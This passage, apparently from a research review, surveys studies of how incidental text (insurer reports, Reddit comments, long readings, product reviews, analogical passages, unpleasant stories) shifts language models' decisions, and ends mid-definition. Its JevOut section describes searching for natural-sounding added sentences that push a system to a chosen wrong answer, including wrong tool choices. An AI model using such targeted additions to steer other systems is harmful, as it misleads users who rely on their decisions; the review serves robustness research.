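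Leaving out the two Chinese models, both from Alibaba, makes the gap between Zheng and colleagues' open-weight and closed-weight models larger. Those two moved by −23.1 points on average after the negative reports, and the other three open-weight models by only −8.1. The check is needed because all three closed-weight models are American. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), which compared eight models from several countries, noted that a difference between open and closed models could equally be one between Western and Chinese models.

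A model's decisiveness also affects the size of a shift. Suppose one model is split 50–50 between caution and boldness on every task, while another always chooses caution on half the tasks and boldness on the rest. Both have an overall rate of 50%. A report may nudge the first model to 40% on every task, but the second will either keep its answer on a task or reverse it completely. GPT-5.6 Luna seems closer to the second model. The width of its interval after negative reports implies that the effects vary between tasks with a standard deviation of about 48 points, which is what we would expect if the reports completely reversed its choice on 36% of the tasks and had no effect on the others. Mistral's standard deviation is about 24 points.

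### Evidence from other comparisons

Closed-weight models may also respond more to what the user seems to want. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models factual questions along with a sentence that stated a wrong answer. With no instructions on how to use the sentence, the three closed-weight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, adopted the wrong answer about 98 to 99% of the time. In a smaller test with instructions to use their own knowledge, the closed-weight models adopted it 6 to 12% of the time, while the two open-weight models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, still did so 51 to 71% of the time.

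The sentence in that experiment addressed the question directly, unlike incidental context. But the result suggests one reason why a good instruction follower's choices might move more in the caution tasks. When a user asks a model to read an external document and then make a decision, without further guidance, the model may respond as if the user wants the document taken into account. Models that are better at inferring what people want may do this more consistently. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether their closed-weight models would ignore the reports if a user told them to.

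In two other experiments, the closed-weight models were steadier. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, asked eight models to recommend which of ten papers best addressed a research query. They kept every title and abstract the same but swapped marks of prestige, including venue, citation count and the authors' publication records, between well-known and obscure papers. Across all models and instructions, the recommendation changed in 39% of cases. The rate was 17.4% for GPT-5.4 and 49.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, and none of the three closed-weight models had a rate above the open-weight models' range.

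In the other experiment, *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* placed short stories, for instance about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral dilemmas with two possible actions. The researchers removed stories sad enough to excuse someone from their usual duties, and separated each story from the dilemma with the word "Later". In dilemmas where both actions broke a moral rule, the unpleasant stories made two of the three small open-weight models significantly less likely to follow the rule under study. GPT-4.1, the only closed-weight model, did not shift significantly from its answers without a story, either in these dilemmas or in two further tests of moral judgement. But when one action was clearly better, unpleasant stories made all four models, including GPT-4.1, less likely to choose it. Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing it fell by over 30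 percentage points on average.

Model size complicates both comparisons, since the open-weight models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters in the first and 3 to 4 billion in the second. Still, if closed-weight models were generally more suggestible, we would expect the opposite result. The gap in the caution tasks seems specific to those models and that set-up.

### Newer closed-weight models

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six newer models with a related method. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after they heard several actors give the same wrong answer. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou instead asked models to fill in a missing word, because choosing words is the most natural task for a language model.

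Each model first completed a sentence 100 times. One sentence was about protests against the "_____ destruction of the rainforest", and GPT-6 Luna most often filled the blank with "relentless". The model then chose from four words, first without any other answers to read and then after a list of answers from invented participants. Of the two words being tested, the participants all chose the one the model had chosen less often without the list.

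When the model had used both words in at least 5% of its own completions, one participant raised the rate of the less popular word by 22 points, and ten participants raised it by 49. The effect with ten participants ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With ten participants, words that the model had never written gained 30 points if they were close in meaning to its favourite, 24 if they were somewhat further away, and zero if their meaning was largely different. No model moved by more than 2 points in any pair containing a word with a largely different meaning.

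These participants answered the same question as the model, so their choices are some weak evidence about which word sounds right, whereas the insurer's report contains no comparable evidence about greeting cards. We therefore cannot infer from the experiment how GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5 would do in the caution tasks. It does show that newer models still change their answers when the alternatives are close, and that a bad alternative gains almost nothing even when ten people recommend it. The caution tasks contain only options that a reasonable person might choose, so we would expect larger shifts there.

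### Opinions from Reddit

For the added text in the opinion tasks, Zheng and colleagues collected 30 passages of about 40 to 150 words that people had written in 27 Reddit discussions. They paired each of their 15 fictional decisions with two passages, one supporting each option. In one decision, a person who expects to stay in the same community can buy a home or keep renting. The passage for buying is by someone who likes fixing things and being responsible for their own property, and the one for renting is by a former owner who loves being able to call maintenance when the washing machine breaks.

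The researchers compared the two opinions directly. In the housing tasks, the difference is

D = 100 × [P(buy | comment for buying) − P(buy | comment for renting)].

In the housing tasks, D averaged 55.5 percentage points over the five open-weight models. It was 39.9 points for the choice between wind and nuclear power, and 27.8 points for the choice between remote and office work. D compares only the two conditions with comments, so a model that leaned towards buying without any comment would not raise it. The no-context baseline is needed only to divide D between the two sides. Compared with that baseline, comments for buying a home raised the probability of buying by 22.9 points and comments for renting lowered it by 32.7, which add up to D apart from rounding.

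The next table divides each total in three ways, each with a different starting point: no added text, neutral comments on the same topic, or neutral comments on another topic. Each figure is the percentage-point increase in the probability of the option the opinion favours.

| Opinion favours | Compared with no text | Compared with on-topic neutral text | Compared with off-topic neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
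| Buying | +22.9 | +23.2 (19.6 to 29.3) | +21.7 (11.0 to 26.0) |
| Renting | +32.7 | +32.4 (10.2 to 41.3) | +33.9 (28.5 to 38.1) |
| Wind power | +15.3 | +12.8 (5.5 to 23.6) | +15.9 (11.2 to 23.3) |
| Nuclear power | +24.6 | +27.2 (24.3 to 31.1) | +24.1 (20.5 to 27.0) |
| Remote work | +20.0 | +12.2 (−2.7 to 29.0) | +18.3 (10.4 to 25.9) |
| Office work | +7.8 | +15.7 (−4.3 to 31.9) | +9.5 (−3.6 to 23.1) |

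For housing and energy, the starting point makes little difference and every interval lies above zero, so the effect must come largely from the opinions themselves.

The result for work arrangements is less certain. Neutral text about the topic seemed to favour remote work, so the estimates depend more on the choice of baseline. With that text as the baseline, both intervals include zero. Results also varied between models. Llama 3.3 70B moved 29.8 points towards remote work after comments in favour of it, but moved 1.8 points away from the office after comments in favour of the office. With five decisions per topic, one unusual comment can change the average considerably.

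The 55-point gap means that the advice depended heavily on which stranger's comment the model read, even though the fictional person's circumstances stayed the same and the description already mentioned the main advantages and disadvantages of both options. This doesn't make the models' new answers wrong, since someone choosing between buying and renting may well want to hear from a former owner.

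### Stated beliefs after a long reading

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of book-length text rather than short Reddit comments. They asked six models to support or oppose 51 political statements on subjects such as gun control, abortion and single-use plastics. The models then read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure and responded to the same statements again. Of the fourteen reading topics, seven leaned conservative and seven progressive. In a second version, the model researched the topic itself with a search agent.

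The researchers also looked for changes in behaviour. In one task, the model works at a border checkpoint and must approve or deny an application from a traveller without documents. A second model, GPT-5-mini, then judges which political position the decision expresses. The table shows the percentage of answers or actions that changed.

| Model | Beliefs after reading | Beliefs after research | Behaviour after reading | Behaviour after research |
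|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight) | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (open-weight) | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

In all six models, reading changed stated beliefs more than research did. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because research agents keep short excerpts and summaries instead of whole texts. Stated beliefs generally moved in the political direction of the reading. After progressive reading, for example, Grok 4's share of conservative answers fell from 41.3% to 26.1%.

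Some of the measured change may be noise. A model that answers a question inconsistently may give a different answer the second time even if it has read nothing in between, and these percentages include such changes. The behaviour measure is also rather indirect. A model that turns away a traveller without documents may be enforcing the checkpoint's rules, regardless of how it would answer questions about immigration policy.

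After reading, all four closed-weight models changed their stated beliefs more than either open-weight model, which is consistent with the caution tasks. Geng and colleagues attribute the open-weight models' smaller shifts to a limited ability to learn from long texts. The order changed when another model tried to persuade the models. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs, the open-weight DeepSeek V3.1 had changed 44.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%.

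A good argument about gun control in a political book is a legitimate reason to change one's mind about gun control. To test whether passages about the survey topic caused the shifts, Geng and colleagues replaced the 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences that scored as most similar in meaning to the topic with a redaction mark. They repeated the test on six texts and ten topics, with Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. In this sample, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after the conservative texts, both when they were unaltered and when 200 sentences were masked. The researchers conclude that the shifts come mainly from the broader framing of the whole text rather than from particular passages about the topic.

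That conclusion may be too strong. If the sentences average 20 words, an 80,000-word book has about 4,000 sentences, so masking 200 leaves 95% of it in place. An author's views on welfare can also come through in sentences that never mention it. Grok 4 still changed 76.7% of its answers when it read only the ten most relevant sentences from the conservative texts, so a small amount of relevant material was enough for most of the effect. For DeepSeek V3.1, the shift after conservative reading fell from 16.7% to 6.7% with 200 sentences masked, although with so few questions this may be chance. The experiment does show that removing the most obviously relevant sentences does not reliably prevent a shift.

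### Could the models be right to move?

The insurer's report describes new procedures that failed after a promising start. The folding method is also new, so the report might be weak evidence that it will fail too. If so, a careful reader should become a little more cautious, and at least part of the measured shift would reflect good reasoning.

How much should such a report matter? Suppose that we live in one of two kinds of world. In the failure-prone kind, 20% of new procedures go wrong on a long run, and in the reliable kind, 5% do. Before reading anything, we give the first a probability of one third and the second two thirds. The chance that the folding method goes wrong is then

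(1/3 × 20%) + (2/3 × 5%) = 10%.

Now suppose that an insurer is twice as likely to publish the negative report in a failure-prone world. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this likelihood ratio:

posterior odds = (1/3 ÷ 2/3) × 2 = 1.

The two worlds are now equally likely, so the chance of failure is (1/2 × 20%) + (1/2 × 5%) = 12.5%. The report doubled the odds of the failure-prone world but raised the risk to the greeting cards by only 2.5 percentage points.

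But a small change in belief can reverse a decision. Say a trial on ten sets costs 20 euros in lost time and would catch any fault, while a fault in the full run would cost 180 euros. At a risk of 10%, the expected loss without a trial is 18 euros, so the centre should use the method on all eighty sets. At 12.5%, the expected loss is 22.50 euros, so it should run the trial. A rational manager would switch from never running the trial to always running it because of one mildly informative report. A large shift in choices therefore does not prove that a model has overreacted.

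One reply is that the reports include disclaimers about their own applicability. If insured losses are overrepresented, we would expect to read about failures in either kind of world, so the likelihood ratio moves closer to 1. With a ratio of 1.1, the risk rises from 10% to only 10.3%, and the centre should still skip the trial. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a disclaimer doesn't make the evidence worthless. Doctors still learn about other patients from medical studies of one group, despite similar caveats.

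A more persuasive reply is that the reports changed more decisions than weak evidence is likely to justify. In the example, the negative report should change the decision only if the trial costs between 18 and 22.50 euros. At 10 euros the centre should run it whatever the report says, and at 40 it should skip it. Claude Opus 4.7's rate of less cautious choices was 82 percentage points higher after the positive reports than after the negative ones. For weak evidence to justify this, about four fifths of its 23 tasks would have to lie in such a narrow band. Some probably do, because the researchers wrote tasks in which both options are defensible, but it would be surprising if that many did.

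Rational updating also can't easily explain why the average shift depends on whether the options are labeled with plain letters or letters in brackets. The label format doesn't change the strength of an insurer's evidence, so at least some of the shift must come from something other than weighing the report.

Economists have a simple way to describe readers who give evidence the wrong weight, and *Fooling Yourself* (2026) uses a version of it to study people's beliefs:

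new log-odds = old log-odds + λ × log(likelihood ratio).

With λ = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and the reader underreacts when λ is below 1 and overreacts when it is above 1. If a signal carries no information, the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the belief should not change whatever the value of λ. People often respond to such signals anyway. If GPT-5.6 Sol's choice rates were its beliefs, the fall from 50.45% to 0.5% would correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 195. A report with a true ratio of 2 would produce that fall only if λ were about 7.6. This probably exaggerates the overreaction, because choices can change abruptly when beliefs change slightly, but nobody has measured what these models believed about the risk before and after reading.

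Models react more moderately in experiments that ask them for probabilities. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models judged scientific hypotheses as evidence accumulated. After sixteen pieces of evidence, Qwen3 without thinking mode had moved furthest towards the truth, multiplying the odds it assigned to the correct answer by about 2.7 (4.37 decibels). Claude Opus 5 had moved least, by a factor of about 1.4. A large movement in such a test can mean either that a model used the evidence well or that it overreacted to everything.

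*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) tested how models revised their estimates of the risk that a patient would need ventilation when given new evidence of varying strength. The models revised their estimates more when the evidence was stronger, as they should. But bad news moved the estimates further than matched good news, by 4.8 percentage points for subtle evidence and 19.7 for strong evidence. The estimates had unequal room to rise and fall, which contributed to the gap for subtle evidence but did not explain the gaps for moderate and strong evidence.

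The caution tasks do not vary the strength of the reports in this way, so they cannot distinguish a reasonable adjustment from an excessive one. Qwen3-32B sometimes writes in its reasoning that a report has limited force and then follows it anyway, but a person might do the same and be right. Zheng and colleagues therefore do not score a more cautious choice as a gain or a loss in accuracy. The results show that reports and opinions from elsewhere affect models' choices, often far more than weak evidence seems to warrant, but proving that a choice is an error requires a task in which the user's criterion settles the answer.

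## Can irrelevant text cause errors when the right answer is fixed?

A shopper asks an assistant for the cheapest charger that meets four requirements. Zheng and colleagues invented both products on the list for their product tasks.

| | Price | USB-C power | USB ports | Plug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper's requirement | A$60 or less | 65 W or more | 2 or more | Australian |
| Aster Q1 | A$49 | 65 W | 2 | Australian |
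| Aster Q2 | A$44 | 60 W | 2 | Australian |

Aster Q2 costs five dollars less but supplies only 60 watts, so it is ruled out regardless of price, and the right answer is Aster Q1. The task also states that the listed specifications are authoritative, so there is no basis for assuming that Aster Q2 performs better than its label suggests.

Before the task, the model reads three customer reviews of Aster Q2. One praises its compact box and calm graphics, another likes the crisp lettering on its labels, and the third describes a courteous reply from customer service. None of them mentions power, ports, plugs or price. This is similar to the hotel-lobby problem, except that an experimenter can mark the answer right or wrong.

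### How the researchers kept the reviews irrelevant

GPT-5.6 wrote the reviews, which are 15 to 35 words long. It received the product's name and category, the aspect to discuss, and whether to praise or criticise. It did not receive prices or specifications, so it could not know which product was the right answer. The instructions ruled out comparisons with other products and remarks about value for money, compatibility or core performance. GPT-5.6 could criticise packaging or a cosmetic mark as long as it didn't imply a malfunction. Zheng and colleagues then read all 288 reviews and confirmed that none of them changed a price or a required specification.

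In 12 of the 24 tasks, the wrong product is cheaper but fails one requirement, as Aster Q2 does. In the other 12, the wrong product meets every requirement but costs more. A shopper who buys a more expensive charger wastes a few dollars, while one who buys a charger that is too weak may have to return it.

### Wrong choices double

Without reviews, the five open-weight models gave the wrong product an average probability of 9.09%. The main comparison averages two conditions, one with reviews praising the wrong product and one with reviews criticising the right one. With these reviews, the wrong product's probability rose in all five models, and the average reached 19.91%, an increase of 10.82 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.90 to 12.83).

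The increase was 13.5 points when the wrong product failed a requirement and 8.1 points when it only cost more. The products that fail a requirement are also cheaper, and the question asks for the lowest price, so Aster Q2 looks like the better choice if a model overlooks the 65-watt requirement. The 5.4-point difference comes from two groups of 12 tasks. It is about 2.7 standard errors, based on a rough calculation from the interval above, so it is probably not due to chance.

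These figures are probabilities, so their practical effect depends on how a system uses them to choose an answer. Suppose a model gives Aster Q2 a 5% chance without reviews and 25% with them. Software that always takes the most probable answer will buy Aster Q1 both times, but software that samples answers according to their probabilities will wrongly buy Aster Q2 in one conversation out of four instead of one out of twenty. An average rise of 10.82 points could come from a few tasks where the most probable answer changed, or from many where it stayed the same but its probability fell.

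A 9% error rate is also rather high for a comparison most people could make in seconds. The models had to answer without writing anything down first. A model that first wrote "65 watts required, 60 offered" would probably make fewer mistakes with or without the reviews, but the product tasks did not test this.

### Being mentioned matters more than being praised

The full design has four kinds of reviews, because each product can receive praise or criticism. The table shows how many percentage points each kind added to the probability of the wrong product.

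| Model | Right product praised | Wrong product praised | Right product criticised | Wrong product criticised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | −2.99 | +19.28 | −0.41 | +19.66 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | +1.21 | +29.91 | +4.26 | +25.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.30 | +17.19 | +5.06 | +16.10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −2.29 | +26.29 | +1.41 | +20.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.53 | +3.52 | +1.70 | +3.59 |
| **Average** | **+0.15** | **+19.24** | **+2.40** | **+17.10** |
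| 95% interval | −1.56 to 1.51 | 16.44 to 22.25 | 0.29 to 4.15 | 14.96 to 19.38 |

The overall figure of 19.91% averages two very different results. Praise for the wrong product raised that product's probability to about 28%, while criticism of the right product raised the wrong product's probability to only about 11.5%.

Surprisingly, the last column shows that criticising the wrong product made the models more likely to choose it, by almost as much as praising it did. These figures suggest that a customer's complaint about Aster Q2's packaging would make a model more likely to choose the Aster Q2. In Gemma and Llama, criticism had a very slightly larger effect than praise.

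Zheng and colleagues use averages to separate the effect of which product a review discusses from the effect of whether the review is positive. Moving the reviews from the right product to the wrong one raised the probability of the wrong choice by 16.89 percentage points. Replacing criticism of a product with praise raised the probability of choosing that product by only 2.19 points, so which product was reviewed mattered nearly eight times as much. A filter that removed only positive reviews would do little to protect the shopper.

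However, reviews of the right product, Aster Q1, left the 9.09% error rate unchanged. If a review simply made a model favour whatever it named, these reviews should have reduced the errors. Praise for the wrong product multiplied its odds of being chosen by about four, and an equally strong effect for Aster Q1 would have cut the error rate to about 2.5%.

One possible explanation is that a review has two effects. It makes the model more error-prone whatever it is about, and it pulls the model towards the product it names. The effects add up when the review concerns the wrong product and largely cancel when it concerns the right one. Let e be the general increase in errors and m the pull of a mention, both in percentage points. Averaging praise and criticism gives

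e + m = 18.2 for reviews of the wrong product,

e − m = 1.3 for reviews of the right product,

so e is about 9.7 and m about 8.4. On this reading, slightly more than half of the damage comes from having any review in the input. Adding percentage points is crude when the starting rate is so low, but the same calculation in log-odds gives a similar split.

Testing the models with reviews of a third charger that isn't on the list would help explain the errors. If these reviews raised errors by about ten points, the models would be easy to distract in general, but if they had no effect, the harm would have to come from the review being about an available option. Zheng and colleagues do not report this test, or one with reviews of both products, which would be closer to what a shopping search returns. A tendency to repeat words from the input may explain part of the effect, although the models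 answered with a label, not a product's name.

Reviews of the wrong product moved Llama 3.3 70B by about 3.5 points, compared with 16 to 30 points for the other four models in the table. Llama is the largest of the five and may be better at checking specifications, but with only one model of that size, we can't tell whether size is the reason. Its choices shifted clearly in the caution tasks, so it isn't hard to influence in general.

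### False claims about wind turbines

In the product tasks, the prompt contains everything a model needs. Zheng and colleagues also tested models on facts they have to know already, using nine false statements about wind energy, including that wind turbines do not work in the winter, that their generators typically last three to four years, and that a turbine anywhere near a house reduces the house's value by 75%. The researchers took the correct verdicts from fact-checkers and other published sources, which the models did not see.

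The model reads a passage of 150 to 200 words about an everyday activity before it judges a statement. Each false statement has its own eight passages, 72 in all. The same passages also come before a true statement on a similar point, for example that building commercial onshore turbines requires concrete and mined metals.

| Model | False claims accepted without a passage (%) | With a passage (%) | Change in points (95% interval) |
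|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 17.36 | 25.86 | +8.50 (4.75 to 12.27) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 13.56 | 36.36 | +22.80 (16.65 to 29.23) |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.53 | 18.93 | +10.40 (5.55 to 15.51) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.94 | 26.53 | +14.59 (1.82 to 28.80) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.29 | 33.25 | +15.96 (4.68 to 29.59) |
| **Average, false claims** | 13.74 | 28.19 | +14.45 (9.12 to 20.28) |
| **Average, true statements** | 88.61 | 88.84 | +0.23 (−4.05 to 5.48) |

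Models accepted false claims roughly twice as often after an irrelevant passage. The rate rose for all nine claims, by about 4 to 27 percentage points. Product reviews had barely affected Llama, but it also accepted false claims almost twice as often after a passage.

Acceptance of true statements hardly changed on average, but the changes for individual models ranged from −5.46 to +5.79 points. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) examines how averages can also hide changes in single answers.

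The results for true statements are weak evidence against one simple explanation, that any passage makes a model more likely to press "Accept". If that were so, acceptance of true statements should have risen too. The models already accepted 88.6% of them, which left a little room for an increase. The odds of accepting a false claim rose by a factor of about 2.5. The same factor would have raised acceptance of true statements to about 95%, an increase of roughly six points, which is just outside the reported interval. The evidence is weak because the averages combine different models and claims.

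A combination of two effects would fit the figures better: a passage may make a model more likely to accept any statement and also less able to tell true statements from false ones. Both effects would raise acceptance of false statements, but they would push acceptance of true statements in opposite directions and could leave the average unchanged. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not by itself isolate a sensitivity to falsehood.

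### Is the sawmill passage really irrelevant?

One of the false statements is that the oil in wind-turbine gearboxes has to be changed every 500 hours, or about every three weeks of continuous running. The example passage for this claim describes a sawmill feed conveyor that "required frequent complete replacement of the lubricating fluid in its drive gearbox". Topping up was not enough, the oil needed replacing again during normal operation, and staff planned their work around the next change. According to the passage, the account comes from the notes of someone involved, who recorded the same pattern on separate occasions.

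The passage makes nearly the same claim about another machine, without mentioning turbines. After reading it, someone who knew nothing about wind power might reasonably think it a little more likely that turbine gearboxes need frequent oil changes too. In the five-way table from Kukreja and colleagues, the passage would count as related context, like the sentence about the capital of France. But unlike that sentence, which contains no information about Germany's capital, the passage provides some evidence about turbine gearboxes.

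The conveyor passage tells us little about the turbine, because staff can reach a conveyor on any working day, while a turbine's gearbox sits at the top of a tower, where frequent servicing would be expensive. The fact-check that Zheng and colleagues cite reports intervals of several years, so a model that accepts the claim is still wrong. But the passage does give a weak reason to accept the claim, so it isn't strictly irrelevant. The rise in acceptance may show that models transfer a property from one machine to another too readily, which would be a failure to weigh weak evidence rather than an effect of irrelevant text. The insurer's reports may also have produced this kind of failure.

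The true statements do not rule out an explanation by analogy either. The true counterpart of the oil claim is that geared turbines require lubricating oil in their gearboxes. The sawmill passage also supports this statement, but it adds little if the model already accepts it. An explanation by analogy therefore predicts much the same pattern as the table shows, with a large rise for false claims and almost none for true ones.

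The origin of the parallel is unclear. The published instructions for writing these passages ask for an everyday setting outside wind energy and do not mention the claim under test. Such a close match is unlikely to be an accident, so the researchers probably specified it in some other way. The result depends heavily on how many of the 72 passages contain a similar parallel.

A simple control would remove the parallel by describing the same sawmill and the same careful notes, but with a torn belt instead of a gearbox that needs new oil. Zheng and colleagues report no control of this kind, and they used each passage with only one claim. Swapping the existing passages between claims would answer much of the question with little extra work. Analogy could not be the reason if the sawmill passage made models more likely to accept the claim that turbines stop in winter, but it would be the obvious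 explanation if the passage affected only the oil claim.

Until someone runs that test, the product result is the stronger evidence that irrelevant text causes errors, because no plausible analogy connects attractive packaging to an extra five watts.

### Unpleasant stories before easy moral choices

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, the independent study that placed short stories before moral dilemmas, also used 687 scenarios in which one action is clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run driver instead of ignoring them. Human annotators had marked which actions broke common moral rules.

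The ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant stories were adapted from a collection of short texts that people had written and rated for emotional tone. In a neutral one, you untangle an elaborate hairdo after a party. In an unpleasant one, you are waiting for a friend at a station when a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve. The table shows the average probability, in per cent, that a model gave to the better action.

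| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.55 | 98.07 | 97.91 | 95.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.20 | 74.69 | 75.71 | 66.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.98 | 99.05 | 98.79 | 86.09 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.82 | 99.71 | 99.64 | 98.75 |

Llama's probability of choosing the better action fell by 29.7 percentage points after an unpleasant story. (The researchers' figure of over 30 points averages the drop across moral rules.) A neutral story lowered it by 20.5 points, more than two thirds as much, so most of the harm to Llama seems to come from general distraction. Unpleasant stories lowered Qwen3-4B's probability by 11.9 points, but pleasant and neutral ones raised it slightly, so the tone or content of the unpleasant stories must have mattered.

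Irrelevant text affected GPT-4.1 by far the least of the models tested, but it still raised the model's chance of choosing the worse action about sevenfold, from 0.18% to 1.25%. A company that handles millions of such decisions might notice the increase, though one that handles a few dozen would not.

Model size did not explain the differences. The one-billion-parameter version of Gemma lost 13.7 points after unpleasant stories, while the larger version lost 1.7. With Llama, the larger version lost more. The one-billion-parameter Llama lost only 3 points, though it started at 64.9% and so had much less room to fall.

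The researchers admit that moral irrelevance is subjective and that they cannot guarantee it for every purpose. The prompt's wording adds to this problem because the stories address the model as "you" and the question afterwards asks what "you" would do. A model might treat this as a request to predict how a person would act after a bad morning, and irritated people do sometimes behave worse. Qwen3-4B's written reasoning supports this suspicion, since after a story about an untidy roommate it included speculation that the user might be in a bad mood and that this could influence the decision.

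On a sample of 50 scenarios, unpleasant stories lowered Qwen3-4B's probability of choosing the better action by 7.4 points when it answered directly, but by only 1.2 points when it reasoned in writing first. An instruction to ignore morally irrelevant circumstances reduced Qwen3-4B's drop from 11.9 points to 1.8, but Llama's grew slightly, from 29.7 to 31.1.

The product tasks leave little doubt about what the model should do, because they state the rule and the model has to pick the product that satisfies it. Still, irrelevant text made models more likely to choose a clearly worse option in both experiments, which came from different research groups and used different texts and mostly different models.

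### How often can one added detail cause a chosen error?

Even a rare failure may be easy to find deliberately. In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) searched for short additions that would turn a correct decision into a particular wrong one. They studied decision models, which return a probability for every option on a fixed list so that other software can act on the result. The models were Jev, a commercial service from TypeSafe AI; two open systems, OpenSourceJev and Von; and a small Qwen model that scored numbered options.

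The decisions came from seven datasets, which included knowledge questions, murder mysteries, legal arguments, and dialogues in which a model must choose the next software tool to call. The researchers kept only the decisions that a system got right without any added text. For each of these, they fixed the target as the wrong option that the system ranked as most likely. Added text counted as successful only if the system then chose that target rather than another wrong answer.

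The added text had to sound natural, leave the correct answer unchanged, and not tell the system what to choose. In one example, a question asked for a definition in climate ethics, and Jev gave the correct option a probability of 97%. After the researchers added a sentence about consequences for later generations, which did not change the definition, Jev gave the targeted wrong option a probability of 54%.

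The targeted flip rate summarises the results:

targeted flip rate = initially correct decisions that at least one addition turns into the target ÷ all initially correct decisions.

The researchers allowed up to 64 tries per decision. For comparison, they also tested a single neutral sentence written without knowledge of the target.

| System | Initially correct decisions | Flipped by one neutral sentence (%) | Flipped within 64 tries (%) |
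|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 508 | 2.2 | 61.4 |
| OpenSourceJev | 328 | 6.4 | 72.6 |
| Von | 328 | 7.6 | 73.2 |
| Qwen scorer | 285 | 8.4 | 64.9 |

The last column describes a worst case. It counts a decision as flipped if even one of 64 additions flipped it, and the researchers were searching for additions that would do so. It does not mean that an ordinary background sentence misleads Jev 61% of the time.

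The number of tries makes an enormous difference. Suppose that every neutral sentence had an independent 2.2% chance of flipping any given decision. The chance of at least one flip in 64 tries would be

1 − 0.978^64 ≈ 76%.

Some real decisions are easier to flip than others, so 64 neutral sentences would probably flip far fewer than this. Still, a low rate for one sentence is compatible with a very high rate when someone can try many. The neutral column mostly fits ordinary use of a search engine, because the engine doesn't select text for its ability to cause errors. Someone who wants a particular wrong answer and can test many versions of a page is closer to the last column.

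Chance fluctuations in the systems' answers do not explain the flips. Xu and colleagues took 100 of Jev's flipped decisions and submitted the same text ten more times. In 97 of them, Jev chose the target at least eight times. The search also flipped decisions that were not close calls, including 45.5% of those in which Jev had given the correct answer a probability of at least 90%.

Three people also checked 250 of the successful additions without knowing which option was the target or what the system had answered. At least two of the three judged that 91.6% of the additions were natural, preserved the correct answer and contained no decisive evidence for a different one. If every doubtful case were counted as a failure, the flip rates would fall by about a twelfth, which would not change the overall conclusion.

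However, added text can be relevant even when it leaves the correct answer unchanged. The rules allowed new facts that bear on the question as long as the original answer remained correct. In a murder mystery, for example, a new detail might make the gardener look more suspicious while the evidence against the cook remains stronger. A careful reader would become a little less sure that the cook did it, so some change in the probabilities would be reasonable, but accusing the gardener would still be a mistake. The experiment therefore measures how easily a system chooses the wrong answer when the right one still has better support, whether the added text is relevant or not.

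Three of the four systems are also small. Von has 395 million parameters, and the two that use Qwen have 1.7 billion each. They score the options without first working through the problem, so their flip rates may not apply to a large assistant that reasons before it answers.

For Jev, the search flipped 40.0% of the initially correct decisions about legal arguments, the lowest rate, and 85.7% of those about which software tool to use, the highest. Choosing the wrong tool can matter more than answering a quiz question incorrectly, because the tool may send a message or change a file before anyone reviews the choice. In a longer task, the system might detect the unexpected result and correct the mistake. Xu and colleagues tested each decision on its own, so their flip rates don't measure how often systems would recover this way.

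## Why can average accuracy look stable while single answers flip?

On average, irrelevant passages barely changed how often models accepted true statements about wind energy, but gains and losses on individual statements may have cancelled out. To find out, researchers have to ask each question many times with and without the added text.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Yanzhe Zhang, Sanmi Koyejo and Diyi Yang did this with meaningless text. They built a vocabulary of 10,000 random strings of three to eight letters, leaving out any that are common in English, and joined them into passages like "nwz grfogdm qzdk cfkywa". Unlike the sawmill passage, which might have suggested something about turbines, these pseudo-words can't suggest anything about the question. Each of the ten passages was 10,000 tokens long, or roughly 3,000 pseudo-words, and came in a separate message before the question.

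The questions came from four benchmarks: 500 each from MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions without answer options), and 190 from GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). Eight models answered each question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice after each of ten passages. The researchers turned reasoning off or used its lowest setting, since longer reasoning makes the answers steadier.

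### Two measures of instability

Write s(i, 0) for the probability that a model answers question i correctly without added text, and s(i, j) for the probability after passage j. With M passages, the average change for that question is

Δi = [s(i, 1) + … + s(i, M)] / M − s(i, 0).

The mean of Δi over all N questions is the ordinary change in accuracy. Instability (INS) ignores the direction of each change:

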